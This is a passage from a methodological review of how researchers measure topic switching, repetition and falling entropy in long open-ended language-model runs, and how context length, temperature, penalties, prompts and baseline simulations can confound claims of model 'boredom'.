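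Strix reports neither the sampling temperature nor the number of runs per model. The post acknowledges that TF-IDF similarity can't detect the same idea in different words. It also cites the paraphrase cycles as support, but a score that compares each output only with the previous one can't detect a two-step cycle. The models scoring about 0.25 may therefore have kept producing new material or alternated between a few texts. A fair test of the claim would use many pairs of models that share training data and size and differ only in routing.

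### Four measures of unpredictability

"Entropy" can refer to the entropy of the next-token distribution, of the words or of the topics. A related measure, the compression ratio, shows how much a compression program can shorten a text.

| Measure | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), where p(v) is the probability that token v comes next | The model's probabilities at every step |
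| Word entropy | −Σ f(w) log₂ f(w), where f(w) is word w's share of the words in a passage | The text |
| Topic entropy | −Σ q(k) log₂ q(k), where q(k) is topic k's share of the turns in a window | Topic labels |
| Compression ratio | Compressed size ÷ original size | The text and a compression program |

The first six turns of the example run are A A B B A C, so the topics' shares are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The topic entropy is

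0.5 × 1 + 0.333 × 1.585 + 0.167 × 2.585 = 1.46 bits.

The last six turns are all C, so their topic entropy is 0. The comparison run has 1 bit of entropy in each half, which reflects its steadier switching.

Topic entropy ignores order. The sequence X Y X Y X Y has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two topics, even though the next topic is always predictable. Researchers can detect this predictability by computing the entropy of the next topic given the current one, which is 0 for this sequence. A reliable estimate requires many switches, because a topic that appears only once has at most one observed successor, which makes what follows it look perfectly predictable.

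Word entropy depends on the length of the passage. A passage of n words can't exceed log₂ n bits, so the limit is about 7.6 bits for 200 words and 5.6 for 50. If replies get shorter over a run, their word entropy will tend to fall even if the model's vocabulary is as varied as before. Comparing passages of equal length avoids this problem, as it does with embeddings.

Compression detects repeated text as far back as the program looks. The common program gzip looks back about 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words, so it can't detect a loop longer than that. Paraphrasing earlier text, rather than copying it, hardly improves the compression. Strix lists the compression ratio as a possible replacement for TF-IDF similarity, and the ratio would reveal a verbatim X Y X Y cycle.

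Next-token entropy describes the choices a model had, unlike the other three measures, which describe the text it wrote. It also changes with the sampling settings. In the two-token example from the start, with scores of 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.84 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.53 bits at 0.5. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts average next-token entropy into a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. An entropy of 2 bits corresponds to a branching factor of 4.

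Calculating entropy exactly requires the probability of every candidate token at each step. For long outputs, Yang and colleagues instead average −log p over the tokens the model actually produced, which requires only one probability per step. They found that this average and the exact value converge as the output gets longer. The method works only if the software samples tokens from those same probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token, the average will be too low.

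### Why next-token entropy falls

A fall in next-token entropy means the model's next word has become easier to predict. This has at least three ordinary causes, so it is not necessarily a sign of boredom.

A loop is the most obvious pattern to look for in self-similarity over time. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) placed copies of a sentence in a model's context by hand and found that each repetition made another more likely. It used artificial loops partly because natural ones often contain stray tokens or small changes, which can also cause exact matching to miss them.

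Even identical loops can have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences to Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and always took its most likely next token. The model fell into a repeating cycle 82% of the time. They then built a second set of prompts that showed each repeated sequence twice, so that the model would continue by copying. Both kinds of prompt led to exactly the same repeated text.

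In the natural loops, entropy was low from the first cycle. In the copied loops, it started high and dropped quickly after the second cycle, until it was low in both. Many of the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, promoted repetition in the natural loops. In the copied loops, a few heads promoted it strongly, while some promoted breaking the cycle.

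Once a loop is obvious, low entropy no longer helps identify its cause, so researchers need the token probabilities from the first cycles. Mahaut and Franzon tracked entropy only in fairly small models and only when the model always chose the most likely token, so the timing may differ in current chat models. Their result still shows that repetition can arise from more than one process.

Accumulating context can lower entropy even when the model isn't stuck in a loop. Yang and colleagues tracked the branching factor of Llama-3-70B across several tasks and found that it usually fell smoothly as the output grew. In a controlled experiment, they replaced the beginnings of outputs and concluded that the decline came mostly from the model conditioning on its own text, regardless of the task. In a long story, for example, the established names, setting and style all narrow what can plausibly follow.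 The branching factor rose again when Yang and colleagues inserted unexpected context.

That rebound makes topic switches harder to interpret. A new subject is unexpected context, so entropy could rise after any switch, including a random one. A rise just after a model switches from tides to tax law therefore does not by itself show that the model has found something more engaging.

The topic can also lower entropy by itself. A run that moves from discussing the meaning of silence to listing the months will show a sharp fall in entropy without any loop or loss of interest, because the list leaves almost no choice of next word. In Yang and colleagues' tests, more informative prompts mainly changed where the branching factor started and how fast it fell, and it ended at roughly the same level across prompts.

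Researchers can partly separate these causes of falling entropy. If the model is looping, the recurrence rate rises as entropy falls. Accumulated context should lower entropy even in runs with no recurrence, and by more later in the run. A well-defined topic should lower entropy from the topic boundary until the model changes topic again. Comparing early and late passages on the same topic removes much of the topic's effect.

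Changes in entropy are easier to compare between models than levels of entropy. Yang and colleagues found that training a base model to act as an assistant cut its branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. Low entropy from an assistant's first sentence is therefore not a sign that its output has become less varied over the transcript.

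### Repeated words without repeated meanings

In Ko and Geiping's twenty-turn debates, word entropy fell steadily, while lexical overlap between consecutive turns generally rose. They measured overlap by the longest sequence of words that two replies share in the same order. It levelled off at around 0.67–0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Semantic similarity, based on embeddings, stayed flat or fell. The conversations also kept moving away from their opening topic.

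A shared template could explain why the wording converged but the meaning didn't. Late in a debate about medical marijuana, GPT-4o mini kept repeating variants of a sentence praising the other speaker's commitment. Such a sentence can keep most of its words while the object of the praise changes. On a TF-IDF score, debates like this would probably look as collapsed as the dense models in the Strix tests, even though the embeddings show no such convergence.

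The fall in word entropy is less informative without reply lengths. Ko and Geiping ran Claude Opus 4.5 for only ten turns, and it ended one debate with replies such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." A two-word reply can have at most 1 bit of word entropy, however original it is.

Ko and Geiping report silhouette scores as evidence that endpoints depend more on the model than on the topic. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items lie close to others with the same label. Final replies scored 0.066 when grouped by model and −0.032 when grouped by topic, both close to zero. The topic score is low partly because Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average embedding before the comparison.

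Ko and Geiping also asked whether each model's replies on different topics became more alike by the end. The spread of final replies was 0.60 times the starting spread for Gemini Flash and 0.63 times for GPT-4o mini, but 1.49 times for Claude Haiku and 1.51 times for Nemotron. Most models therefore seem not to have converged on a single point. However, six of the eight models have the same starting spread to four decimal places (0.3132), which is unlikely if they wrote turn 1 themselves. Turn 1 is probably the shared opening statement that the researchers supplied. If so, the ratios compare the researchers' text with the models' text and can't show whether a model's own replies converged.

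### Fitting a trajectory

Ko and Geiping summarised changes in conversational style by comparing the first three turns with the last three. Agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.279 to 0.688. It could have climbed steadily, risen early and levelled off, or jumped once. A jump suggests an event that researchers can look for in the transcript, while a steady climb suggests a process such as accumulating context.

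To tell them apart, researchers can divide each run into equal blocks, compute a score y for each block t, and fit three curves:

- Steady slope: y(t) = a + bt
- Plateau: y(t) = c + (a − c) exp(−t/k), which starts at a and levels off at c
- Change point: y(t) = a before block t*, and c from t* on

Suppose the recurrence rates in six blocks are 0.30, 0.32, 0.28, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.68. The best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.10 per block and leaves a total squared error of 0.065. A change point at the fourth block leaves an error of 0.0016, so it describes this run far better than the line does.

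A program that tries every change point will always find a best one, even in noise. Researchers should run the same search on simulated series that have no jump but have the same slope and the same correlation between neighbouring blocks. They should accept a jump in the real data only if adding it to the fit reduces the error more than it does in almost all the simulated series. The plateau curve has one more parameter than the straight line, so a slightly smaller error isn't enough reason to prefer it.

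Fitting each run separately is important because averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. If five runs of six blocks each jump from 0.2 to 0.8, one after the first block, one after the second, and so on, their average rises in a straight line (0.20, 0.32, 0.44, 0.56, 0.68, 0.80). Plotting the individual runs behind the average would show the jumps.

The report can then give the share of runs that each curve fits best and the median time of the jump. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers can draw the same number of runs at random with replacement, recompute both figures, repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range of the middle 95% of results for each. Ko and Geiping did this with 2,000 draws, but they resampled debate topics, so their intervals measure how much results vary between topics and not between repeated runs of the same debate.

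To show a plateau, researchers should decide beforehand how small a slope counts as flat, then check that the late slope's whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A nonsignificant slope isn't enough, because with three noisy runs almost no slope would differ significantly from zero. Runs that haven't levelled off or jumped by the end should stay in the analysis as censored observations, like an unfinished last topic.

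Even a clear plateau doesn't show how hard it would be to move a run off it. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) combines recurrence with controlled changes to the text to estimate how easily a run leaves the region it has settled in. Two runs could have identical curves until someone adds new text, even if one would leave its region after a single new sentence and the other would return to its old phrases after ten.

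## Context length, temperature and prompt wording

Context length, temperature and prompt wording are the settings most likely to make a run change subject more often or start to repeat itself. Each can produce a pattern that looks like boredom in a model that wouldn't show it under other settings.

### Why time and context length are hard to separate

Suppose a model writes 200 tokens per turn and discusses only tides for 50 turns. Its context now holds about 10,000 tokens, and turn number, context length and time on topic have all increased together. If the model then switches to limpets, we can't tell from the transcript which of them contributed to the switch. Disengagement would depend on the time spent on tides, but a long context could have its own effect, for instance by making the opening prompt a tiny part of the input.

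The software can also cause a switch directly. If the context window holds 8,000 tokens, this run fills it at turn 40, and every later turn pushes out an old one. The sentence that introduced tides may be among the first removed. Other programs summarise old turns when the window is nearly full. A summary might reduce 30 turns about tides to one line and list two abandoned subjects beside it, which makes all three look equally current. The model may then return to one of the abandoned subjects.

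To check whether deleting or summarizing earlier text causes topic switches, researchers can change the size of the context window. If switches cluster around turn 40 with an 8,000-token window and around turn 80 with a 16,000-token window, the deletions or summaries are probably causing them. The simplest precaution is to use a window large enough to hold the whole run. Where that isn't possible, the log should record every deletion and summary so that researchers can repeat the analysis without the switches that closely follow one.

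A memory system can make subjects come and go too. Kong and colleagues tested a retrieval rule that was meant to add variety by blocking a stored message for two rounds after the software had retrieved it in two successive rounds. A subject that reached the model only through that message would disappear and could then return on a schedule set by the software. The retrieval system that included this rule didn't reliably increase semantic diversity. When they removed long-term memory from GPT-4-mini, its vocabulary grew, but semantic diversity fell both within and between runs. Novelty scores can therefore depend on how much history is available to the model.

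### Do longer prompts make models change topic?

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, studied the effect of input length, first with mathematics and then with tests on large models. Their theorems concern a model with a single attention layer, which gives each position in the input a weight. The weights add up to 1. Under their assumptions, a token's score is

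score(k) = Σ a(i), summed over every position i that holds token k,

where a(i) is the weight of position i. The model always outputs the token with the highest score.

One paper defines a topic as a set of priority rankings, one for each possible last token, that specify which tokens should be preferred next. It compares a model trained on topic A with a model trained on topics A and B, giving both the same input from topic A. The paper calls it a change of topic if the second model's top choices do not include the first model's.

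In one of their examples, with words in place of numbered tokens, the input contains "moon" once and "water" three times. The model trained on topic A gives "moon" a weight of 0.7 and each "water" 0.1, so "moon" has the higher total weight, 0.7 to 0.3. Training on both topics changes the weights to 0.4 for "moon" and 0.2 for each "water", so "water" has the higher total, 0.6 to 0.4.

The theorems rest on four main assumptions:

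- The output layer scores each token separately, as in the formula above.
- In the training data, the correct next token always appears somewhere in the input.
- The weights never produce a tie by numerical accident.
- The training data for a topic contain enough examples to recover all its priority rankings.

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez also assume a particular training objective and analyze the model with its weights at the limit that training approaches. They prove three main results. First, adding topic B to the training data never reverses topic A's order of priorities, though it can turn a difference into a tie. Second, a change of topic requires some lower-priority token to appear more often in the input than every top-priority token, as "water" does in the example. Third, if the input tokens are drawn independently at random and each top-priority token is more likely than any lower-priority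 one, the probability of a topic change approaches zero as the input gets longer. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the more likely tokens almost certainly appear more often in a long enough sample.

The third theorem describes very long inputs, but the rate of topic changes doesn't fall steadily as inputs get longer. In simulations with ten tokens, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez found a rate of 0% at an input length of 4, 1.40% at 16, 0.86% at 64 and 0% at 512. Increasing the overlap between topics, which they call ambiguity, didn't make changes more common. The rate fell from 1.52% to 0.72% as they added connections to the priority rankings.

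The theory's simplified model differs greatly from a real run that switches topic, for example from tides to limpets. The simplified model can only output words that are already in its input, because any other token has a score of zero. The theory also assumes independent draws, which doesn't hold when a model continues its own text. If a low-priority word starts to repeat, each repetition adds to its count and makes the next one more likely.

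Their tests on modern models used GPT-4o, Llama-3.3, Claude-3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, all at temperature 0. The material was 100 research papers published in March 2025, after the models' training data ended. For each paper, the test had these steps:

1. Take the first 10 to 150 words of the abstract.
2. Retrieve three relevant excerpts of 800 tokens from the same paper, and three from an unrelated paper.
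3. Ask the model to continue the abstract, once with excerpts from its own paper and once with excerpts from both.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between the two continuations, and average it over five unrelated papers.

A high similarity means the unrelated excerpts made little difference. Similarity tended to rise with prompt length in all four models. It generally rose again in a second test, which used 310 to 1,210 words from the introductions of 50 papers, though only marginally for DeepSeek-V3. Similarity did not clearly drop for papers with more ambiguous topics when the prompt was fixed at 80 words. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that neither longer prompts nor more ambiguous ones appreciably increase spontaneous topic change.

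That conclusion is broader than the test, which measures only resistance to a distraction. A model that drifted to the same third subject in both conditions would still get a high similarity score. A longer prompt also leaves less of the abstract to write, which alone could make the two continuations more similar.

The total context barely grew in the main test either. The excerpts from the paper contained about 2,400 tokens, and increasing the abstract text from 10 to 150 words added fewer than 200 tokens, or about 8%. The text on the original topic therefore grew much more, proportionally, than the context as a whole.

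The results are evidence against the idea that a longer prompt makes a model stray from its subject. They don't show what happens after a model has written 50,000 tokens of its own with no instruction to continue anything. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez leave longer contexts and model-written input to future work. They also tested no people, so their contrast with human thought depends on earlier research.

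### Changing the length and keeping the content

To test directly how earlier text affects topic switching, a researcher can start some runs with 10,000 tokens that the same model wrote in another run under the same settings, then introduce a new topic. Other runs start the same topic with no earlier text. Neither group has spent any time on the topic yet, so a difference in how soon they leave it must come from the earlier text.

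The history should be the same kind of text as the run, because 10,000 tokens of legal contracts would change the style as well as the length. It should also switch topics at about the usual rate, since a model may imitate a history that changes subject every turn. A separate question is whether repetitive and varied histories of equal length have different effects.

Researchers can also keep the context short throughout a run by showing the model only the opening prompt and the latest few thousand tokens. But this removes from the context what the model wrote earlier about the current topic, so a model that stays on a topic such as tides may be unable to detect that it is repeating itself.

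### Temperature

A vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens that, at a high temperature, they can together be more likely than a sensible one. Suppose one sensible token has a score of 15 and 50,000 others have a score of 0. The sensible token has a 98.5% chance of being sampled at a temperature of 1, but only a 3.5% chance at a temperature of 2.

Much smaller effects can still cause topic switches. If one token in 2,000 sends the text in a new direction, about 10% of 200-token passages will contain such a token. The run would then stay on each topic for about ten passages on average, and its switch hazard would not depend on how long the topic had lasted. A low temperature favours repetition instead, because a model that nearly always picks the most likely token can easily fall into a loop. Temperature can therefore produce either constant switching or endless repetition, both of which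 are popularly read as signs of boredom.

Kong and colleagues ran four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2, with three runs of 200 rounds for each model at each temperature. The table compares temperatures 0 and 2 for the models whose changes they report in most detail. Semantic diversity is again measured as embedding distance.

| Measure | Phi-4, from 0 to 2 | GPT-4-mini, from 0 to 2 |
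|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 36 times as large | 21 times as large |
| Semantic diversity within a run | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
| Semantic diversity between runs | 0.45 → 0.02 | 0.27 → 0.04 |

The hottest runs appear by far the most inventive when measured by vocabulary alone, but appear to have hardly moved when measured by embeddings alone. The reason for this difference is visible in the transcripts. At a temperature of 2, Phi-4 was already producing a jumble of names, word fragments and code in round 2.

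Incoherent text can have a low embedding distance for two reasons. First, the embedding of a long passage reflects its overall mix of content. Two large random samples from a dictionary share few rare words, but they have much the same mix, so their embeddings can be close. Second, the measure compares later text with the first ten rounds. If those rounds are also nonsense, a low distance means only that the run was nonsense throughout.

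Kong and colleagues found that movement within runs was largest at intermediate temperatures, forming roughly an upside-down U across all five settings. They don't claim that higher temperatures generally reduce diversity. They suggest that moderate randomness helps a conversation move while leaving it coherent enough to develop a subject, but they didn't test this explanation.

The runs weren't identical even at a temperature of 0. Each run gave the agents different names and identifiers, which entered the conversation and could change its direction. Runs at temperature 0 therefore still need to be repeated with different starting conditions.

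To control for temperature, researchers should use a short pilot to find a range of temperatures at which people can still follow the text. They can then run the whole study at two settings within that range. A pattern that reflects disengagement should appear at both, even if the overall switch rate differs. Researchers should also hold other sampling limits constant, such as top-p, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

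### Repetition penalties and fixed temperatures

A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that the text has already used. One common version is

s′(i) = s(i) − αc(i),

where s(i) is the original score of token i, c(i) is the number of times it has appeared and α is the size of the penalty. With α = 0.5, a word that has appeared ten times loses 5 points. At a temperature of 1, this divides its odds against any unused word by about 148.

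A penalty on repeated words may be the most misleading setting for a study of boredom. A discussion of tides needs the word "tide", but the penalty makes the word harder to use each time it appears, so the longer the topic lasts, the more strongly the software pushes the model away from it. The penalty alone could produce a rising switch hazard, the pattern expected from disengagement. Researchers should set such penalties to zero and check whether the service applies one by default.

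Kong and colleagues tested a related method, history-conditioned avoidance decoding, on Llama-3-8B. The method is meant to steer the output away from earlier text. It increased the vocabulary but didn't reliably raise semantic diversity within runs, and it reduced diversity between runs. This is another case in which the model used new words without expressing a wider range of meanings, though it doesn't show how an ordinary repetition penalty would affect switch rates.

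Some commercial services don't let users set the temperature, especially for reasoning models. Researchers can still compare two prompts or two context lengths on such a model, because the unknown temperature is probably the same in both. But they can't directly compare its switch rate with that of a model they ran at a chosen temperature. Even two models set to temperature 1 may differ greatly in randomness, since the most likely token may have a 95% chance in one model and a 40% chance in the other. When token probabilities are available, matching the models' next-token entropy over the first few passages is fairer than matching their temperatures.

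### Openings that name no topic

An opening can influence the subject of a text even if it doesn't mention a topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models 36 short openings with no stated topic. The openings came in six styles, including conversational phrases ("Actually,"), article openings ("This article presents,") and bare punctuation. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens at a temperature of 1.

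Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Models often responded to an opening such as "Let's think step by step" by asking what the user wanted to think about when the template was present, but continued the text without it.

The model families clearly differed in what they wrote most often. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote literature most often, but only in 9.1% of texts. Religion made up 4.6% of the DeepSeek models' texts and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. When a run returns to programming, the model may therefore be returning to a subject it often writes about anyway, whether or not it has exhausted the previous one.

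The style of the opening also affected the topics. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational phrases, step-by-step openings and punctuation, while article openings led to more medicine and biology. To check whether the exact wording mattered, Kwon and Zou divided the openings into two sets, each with three from every style. The two sets produced similar mixes of topics, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.064 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. But this compares averages over 18 openings, so it could miss large differences between individual openings.

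Loops appeared in this setting without a long conversation. Kwon and Zou counted a text as repetitive if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. This happened in 6.8% of texts overall, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Alibaba's Qwen models. More than 96% of these loops continued until the token limit. Phrases from assistant training, such as "let me know" and "feel free to", appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive texts, even though there was no user to address.

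These results describe where a text starts and what it is mostly about. Each text received one broad topic label, so the study doesn't show how often a model changed subject within a text.

### Roles, permission and instructions to explore

The models that Ko and Geiping studied still settled into different regions when neutral "discussants" replaced the supporter and opposer. But the neutral conversations also began with a statement about a controversial issue, so this check is weak evidence of what the models would do with no topic.

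Kong and colleagues compared their default prompt, "take any action you want", with several alternatives, none of which reliably increased semantic diversity. One told the models to treat their memories as a blacklist and to differ from them in at least three respects, such as subject, setting and format. Another limited the models to history before 1900 and required every message to introduce a topic unrelated to the earlier ones.

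Prompt wording may still affect topic switching. A model that obeyed the history prompt would switch topic in every message, but ten-round intervals could hide those switches. Researchers need to count switches separately for each prompt.

The three usual kinds of opening can each produce a different false sign:

| Opening | What the model may do | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Do what you want" | Ask what the user wants, or announce a list of activities and work through it | The question looks like apathy, and the list adds planned switches |
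| "Explore" | Move to new subjects because that is what exploring usually means | Obedience looks like leaving an exhausted topic |
| Bare continuation | Follow the conventions of an article, a story or an exam paper | An article's single subject looks like deep interest, and a quiz looks like restlessness |

Szeider's agent program is an example of an "explore" opening, with similarity warnings on top.

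A bare continuation differs from a chat prompt in both the instruction and the chat template. Kwon and Zou's evidence suggests that the template matters a great deal. They asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver when the template was used, but without it the answers also included mirrors, architects, currency and shadows. To isolate the effect of the instruction, researchers should present every wording in the same format.

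An assistant model run without the template still differs from a base model, because the assistant training is still in its weights. All 16 of Kwon and Zou's models had this training. A stricter test is to let a base model continue its own text from a neutral opening. If it settles or loops as the assistant version does, neither the instructions nor the assistant training is necessary for the pattern. There is already some evidence of this for loops, since the base model Pythia-1.4B looped often in Mahaut and Franzon's study. Researchers would still need to repeat the test with topic-neutral openings and ordinary sampling.

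### A small crossed design

Changing one setting at a time can hide combined effects. A high temperature might cause topic switches only when the context is long, for example. A crossed design uses every combination of settings:

- **Context:** it grows normally, starts with 10,000 tokens of history, or never exceeds 4,000 tokens.
- **Temperature:** two values from the coherent range, such as 0.7 and 1.
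- **Opening:** "Do what you want", "Explore", or a neutral phrase to continue.

Three kinds of context, two temperatures and three openings make 18 combinations. With ten runs of each, the study has 180 runs, and every run contributes to all three comparisons. There are 60 runs for each kind of context, 90 for each temperature and 60 for each opening. If each run has 101 passages of 200 tokens, the models write about 3.6 million tokens in total.

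All the runs should use a model with downloadable weights and no chat template, so that the three openings differ only in wording. The opening should stay at the top of the context throughout each run. Otherwise, it would soon drop out of the shorter contexts, and differences between context lengths would partly reflect whether the prompt was still present.

Researchers can then model the switch hazard h, counted here in passages:

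log[h / (1 − h)] = a(d) + b₁ × late + b₂ × long + b₃ × hot + w + u.

Here a(d) depends on the number of passages already spent on the topic. "Late" is 1 in the second half of a run and 0 in the first. "Long" is 1 when the context exceeds 10,000 tokens, and "hot" is 1 at the higher temperature. The term w differs between openings, and u lets each run have its own tendency to switch. The left side is the log odds of a switch, so a coefficient b multiplies the odds by exp(b).

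Suppose the study produces these invented results, with 3,000 chances to switch in each cell:

| Context | First half of the run | Second half of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Grows normally | 120 switches (4%) | 360 switches (12%) |
| Starts with a history | 360 switches (12%) | 360 switches (12%) |
| Stays short | 120 switches (4%) | 120 switches (4%) |

In the normal runs, the switch rate triples as the run progresses. A researcher who had collected only these runs could wrongly attribute the increase to position in the run rather than context length. No statistical adjustment could separate the two, because they have the same value at every point in those runs.

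The other two groups make it possible to separate the effect of context length from the effect of being late in the run. Across all the runs, the switch rate rises from 6.7% in the first half to 9.3% in the second. When the model includes only "late", the odds of a switch appear to be 1.44 times as high in the second half. When it also includes "long", a long context multiplies the odds by 3.27, and being late in the run multiplies them by exactly 1, which means it has no effect.

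The runs that start with a history provide the clearest evidence, because they switch topics often from the beginning, before the model could have run out of new ones. The short-context runs would be ambiguous by themselves, since their switch rate could also be low because the context no longer showed how much the model had written.

Real results would be less tidy, and researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs within each combination of settings. They should also check whether the effect of time on topic, a(d), differs between temperatures or openings. If the hazard rises with time on topic only under "Explore", the instruction is a more likely explanation than boredom.

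## Reference transcripts: shuffled, simulated and human

A crossed design might show that a long context raises the switch rate from 4% to 12%, but not whether 4% is already high. To judge that, researchers need reference transcripts from a process without disengagement, or from people whose behaviour they understand better, and each type of reference suits a different question.

| Reference | Question |
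|---|---|
| The run's own turns in random order | Does the run stay on topics longer than its mix of topics would produce by chance? |
| A simulated random walk | Could gradual drift produce this much movement? |
| A simulated chain of topics with a constant switch hazard | Does the chance of leaving a topic depend on the time already spent on it? |
| The same model on a set task | Does the pattern appear only when there is no task? |
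| The same model with outside input | Does it appear only when nothing new comes in? |
| People thinking aloud or writing | Do people with nothing to do show it too? |

### Shuffling the run

The example run A A B B A C C C C C C C has three switches. Shuffling its 12 labels keeps the topics and destroys their sequence. If n(k) is the number of turns on topic k and N is the total, the average number of switches over all possible orders is

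(N² − Σ n(k)²) / N.

Randomly shuffling a run with three turns on topic A, two on B and seven on C gives an average of (144 − 62)/12, or about 6.8, topic switches. Only 60 of the 7,920 distinct orders have three switches or fewer, so random order is a poor explanation for this run.

Almost any coherent text switches topics less often than a shuffled copy of itself, because neighbouring turns usually share a subject. The shuffle is more useful for comparing runs with different mixes of topics. Suppose two runs of 100 turns each have 15 switches. One spends 90 turns on tides and 10 on bees, so random order would give it 18 switches on average. The other spends 50 turns on each topic, so random order would give it 50. The first run switches nearly as often as it would in random order, while the second stays on each topic far longer than chance would predict.

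Researchers can also shuffle whole topic segments, which keeps the dwell times but changes when they occur. The example's longest segment comes last, as it would if the run had settled. If segments on the same topic can't be adjacent, only 12 orders are possible, and the longest segment comes last in two of them, so it would end up there by chance one time in six.

A third version, the most relevant to disengagement, shuffles the passages inside each segment. Distance from the nearest earlier passage tends to fall within a segment anyway, just as it does over a whole run. Recomputing the distances after each shuffle preserves that bias, so any extra fall in the real order needs another explanation. For example, suppose a segment has four passages and the last is a copy of the third. The last passage would also be a copy of an earlier one in half of all shuffled orders, so a single segment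 shows nothing. If ten out of ten such segments ended this way, the chance of shuffling producing the same result would be about one in 1,000.

### Simulating drift

A random walk simulates drift by starting at the run's first embedding and repeatedly moving in a random direction. Its step sizes are drawn from the real distances between neighbouring passages. If neighbours have an average cosine similarity of c, passages k steps apart have an expected similarity of c^k. With c = 0.9, the similarity falls to 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50.

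In Kong and colleagues' topic-free runs, distance from the opening plateaued, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. A random walk would average about the same distance if neighbouring ten-round intervals were only 0.003 apart, but its distance would still be growing by about 0.023 per 100 rounds, roughly 20 times the slope they estimated. This suggests that something other than free drift kept the real runs near where they began. It could have been an attractor state, or simply the prompt, which stayed in every agent's input.

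A random walk matched only to the step size between neighbouring passages drifts too fast, because passages on one topic differ in ways that don't accumulate. Suppose the real similarity is 0.60 between neighbours, 0.59 two passages apart and 0.58 three apart. The matched walk would give 0.60, 0.36 and 0.22. A better simulation adds random variation around a slowly moving centre, and fits the amount of variation and the centre's movement to the real similarities at several gaps. It can also move only among real passages from other runs, which keeps it out of regions of the embedding space that contain no text.

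A random walk can reproduce a gradual change of subject, but it hardly ever returns to an earlier subject because an embedding space has so many dimensions. It makes abrupt jumps only if the real steps include some.

Steady drift in one direction can produce a rising switch hazard without any topic being exhausted. If a run turns 15 degrees with each passage and every topic is 60 degrees wide, it will change topic every four passages. The hazard is zero for the first three passages on a topic and 100% after the fourth. Researchers who find a rising hazard therefore need to compare it with directed drift as well as with a random walk.

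### Simulating a constant switch hazard

A topic chain generates a sequence of topic labels instead of embeddings. At each turn it switches topic with a fixed probability, which reproduces the average switch rate of the real runs. After a switch, it draws the next topic according to how often each one appears in those runs, so it can return to earlier topics. Because its probability of switching doesn't depend on how long a topic has lasted, the chain is a suitable baseline for detecting such a dependence in real runs.

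The comparison has four steps:

1. Simulate one run for each real run, with the same number of turns and the same switch rate.
2. Compute the statistic of interest, such as the rise in hazard between the second and tenth turns on a topic, over the whole simulated set.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Count how many simulated sets have a value at least as extreme as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,001. If 12 do, the p-value is 0.013.

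Researchers should choose the statistic before looking at the run. At the example run's switch rate of 3/11, the probability that the last six transitions contain no switch is about 15%, but the probability of six transitions in a row without a switch anywhere in the run is 35%.

The chain should also give each topic its own hazard, since a mixture of short-lived and long-lived topics makes the pooled hazard fall as time on a topic increases. The simulated labels need the same cleaning as the real ones. A rule that ignores topics lasting only one passage removes every switch that occurs after a single passage on a topic, so it would make a constant hazard appear to rise.

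Ruling out a constant hazard doesn't establish disengagement either. *Dynamics of the stream of thought* applies an accumulation-to-threshold model to human thinking, a type of model in which a quantity builds up until it reaches a limit and triggers a change. If that quantity is just elapsed time, the hazard rises even when there is plenty left to say about the topic.

### The same model with a task

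A long text on a set task shows how the model writes when it has a reason to continue. If a 50,000-token guide to the seashore becomes as repetitive and predictable as a free run, those changes can occur even when the model has a task.

The assigned task affects the switch rate. A guide to one species of limpet would have a low rate because the task fixes the subject. An almanac leaves the choice of subjects open, but its format requires a new one for each entry, so its switch rate is not comparable with a free run's. Researchers can instead compare how quickly novelty falls within the almanac's entries and within the free run's topics.

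### The same model with outside input

A run may narrow because nothing new reaches the model. Kong and colleagues tested this in GPT-4-mini by introducing unrelated material every 30 rounds. Semantic diversity fluctuated but didn't reliably rise. This is only modest evidence that occasional new material isn't enough, because it comes from three runs of 200 rounds with one model.

A much larger body of evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other while people configure and steer them. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June 2026. They analysed 30,076 regularly active agents, interviewed 11 of the people running them and surveyed 53.

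Each agent's variety was measured as the mean pairwise distance between its posts and comments in one week. Among accounts followed for at least eight weeks, agents averaged 0.49 and individual Reddit users 0.79. For scale, two unrelated posts by different Reddit users were about 0.89 apart.

The agents' variety also fell by 0.013 per week over their first four weeks, while the Reddit users' didn't decline. Changes on the platform don't explain the fall, because older agents were less varied than newer ones within the same week. The total loss of about 0.04 is small compared with the gap of 0.30 between agents and people. Most of that gap was there from the start, so it reflects how the agents write more than their becoming stuck.

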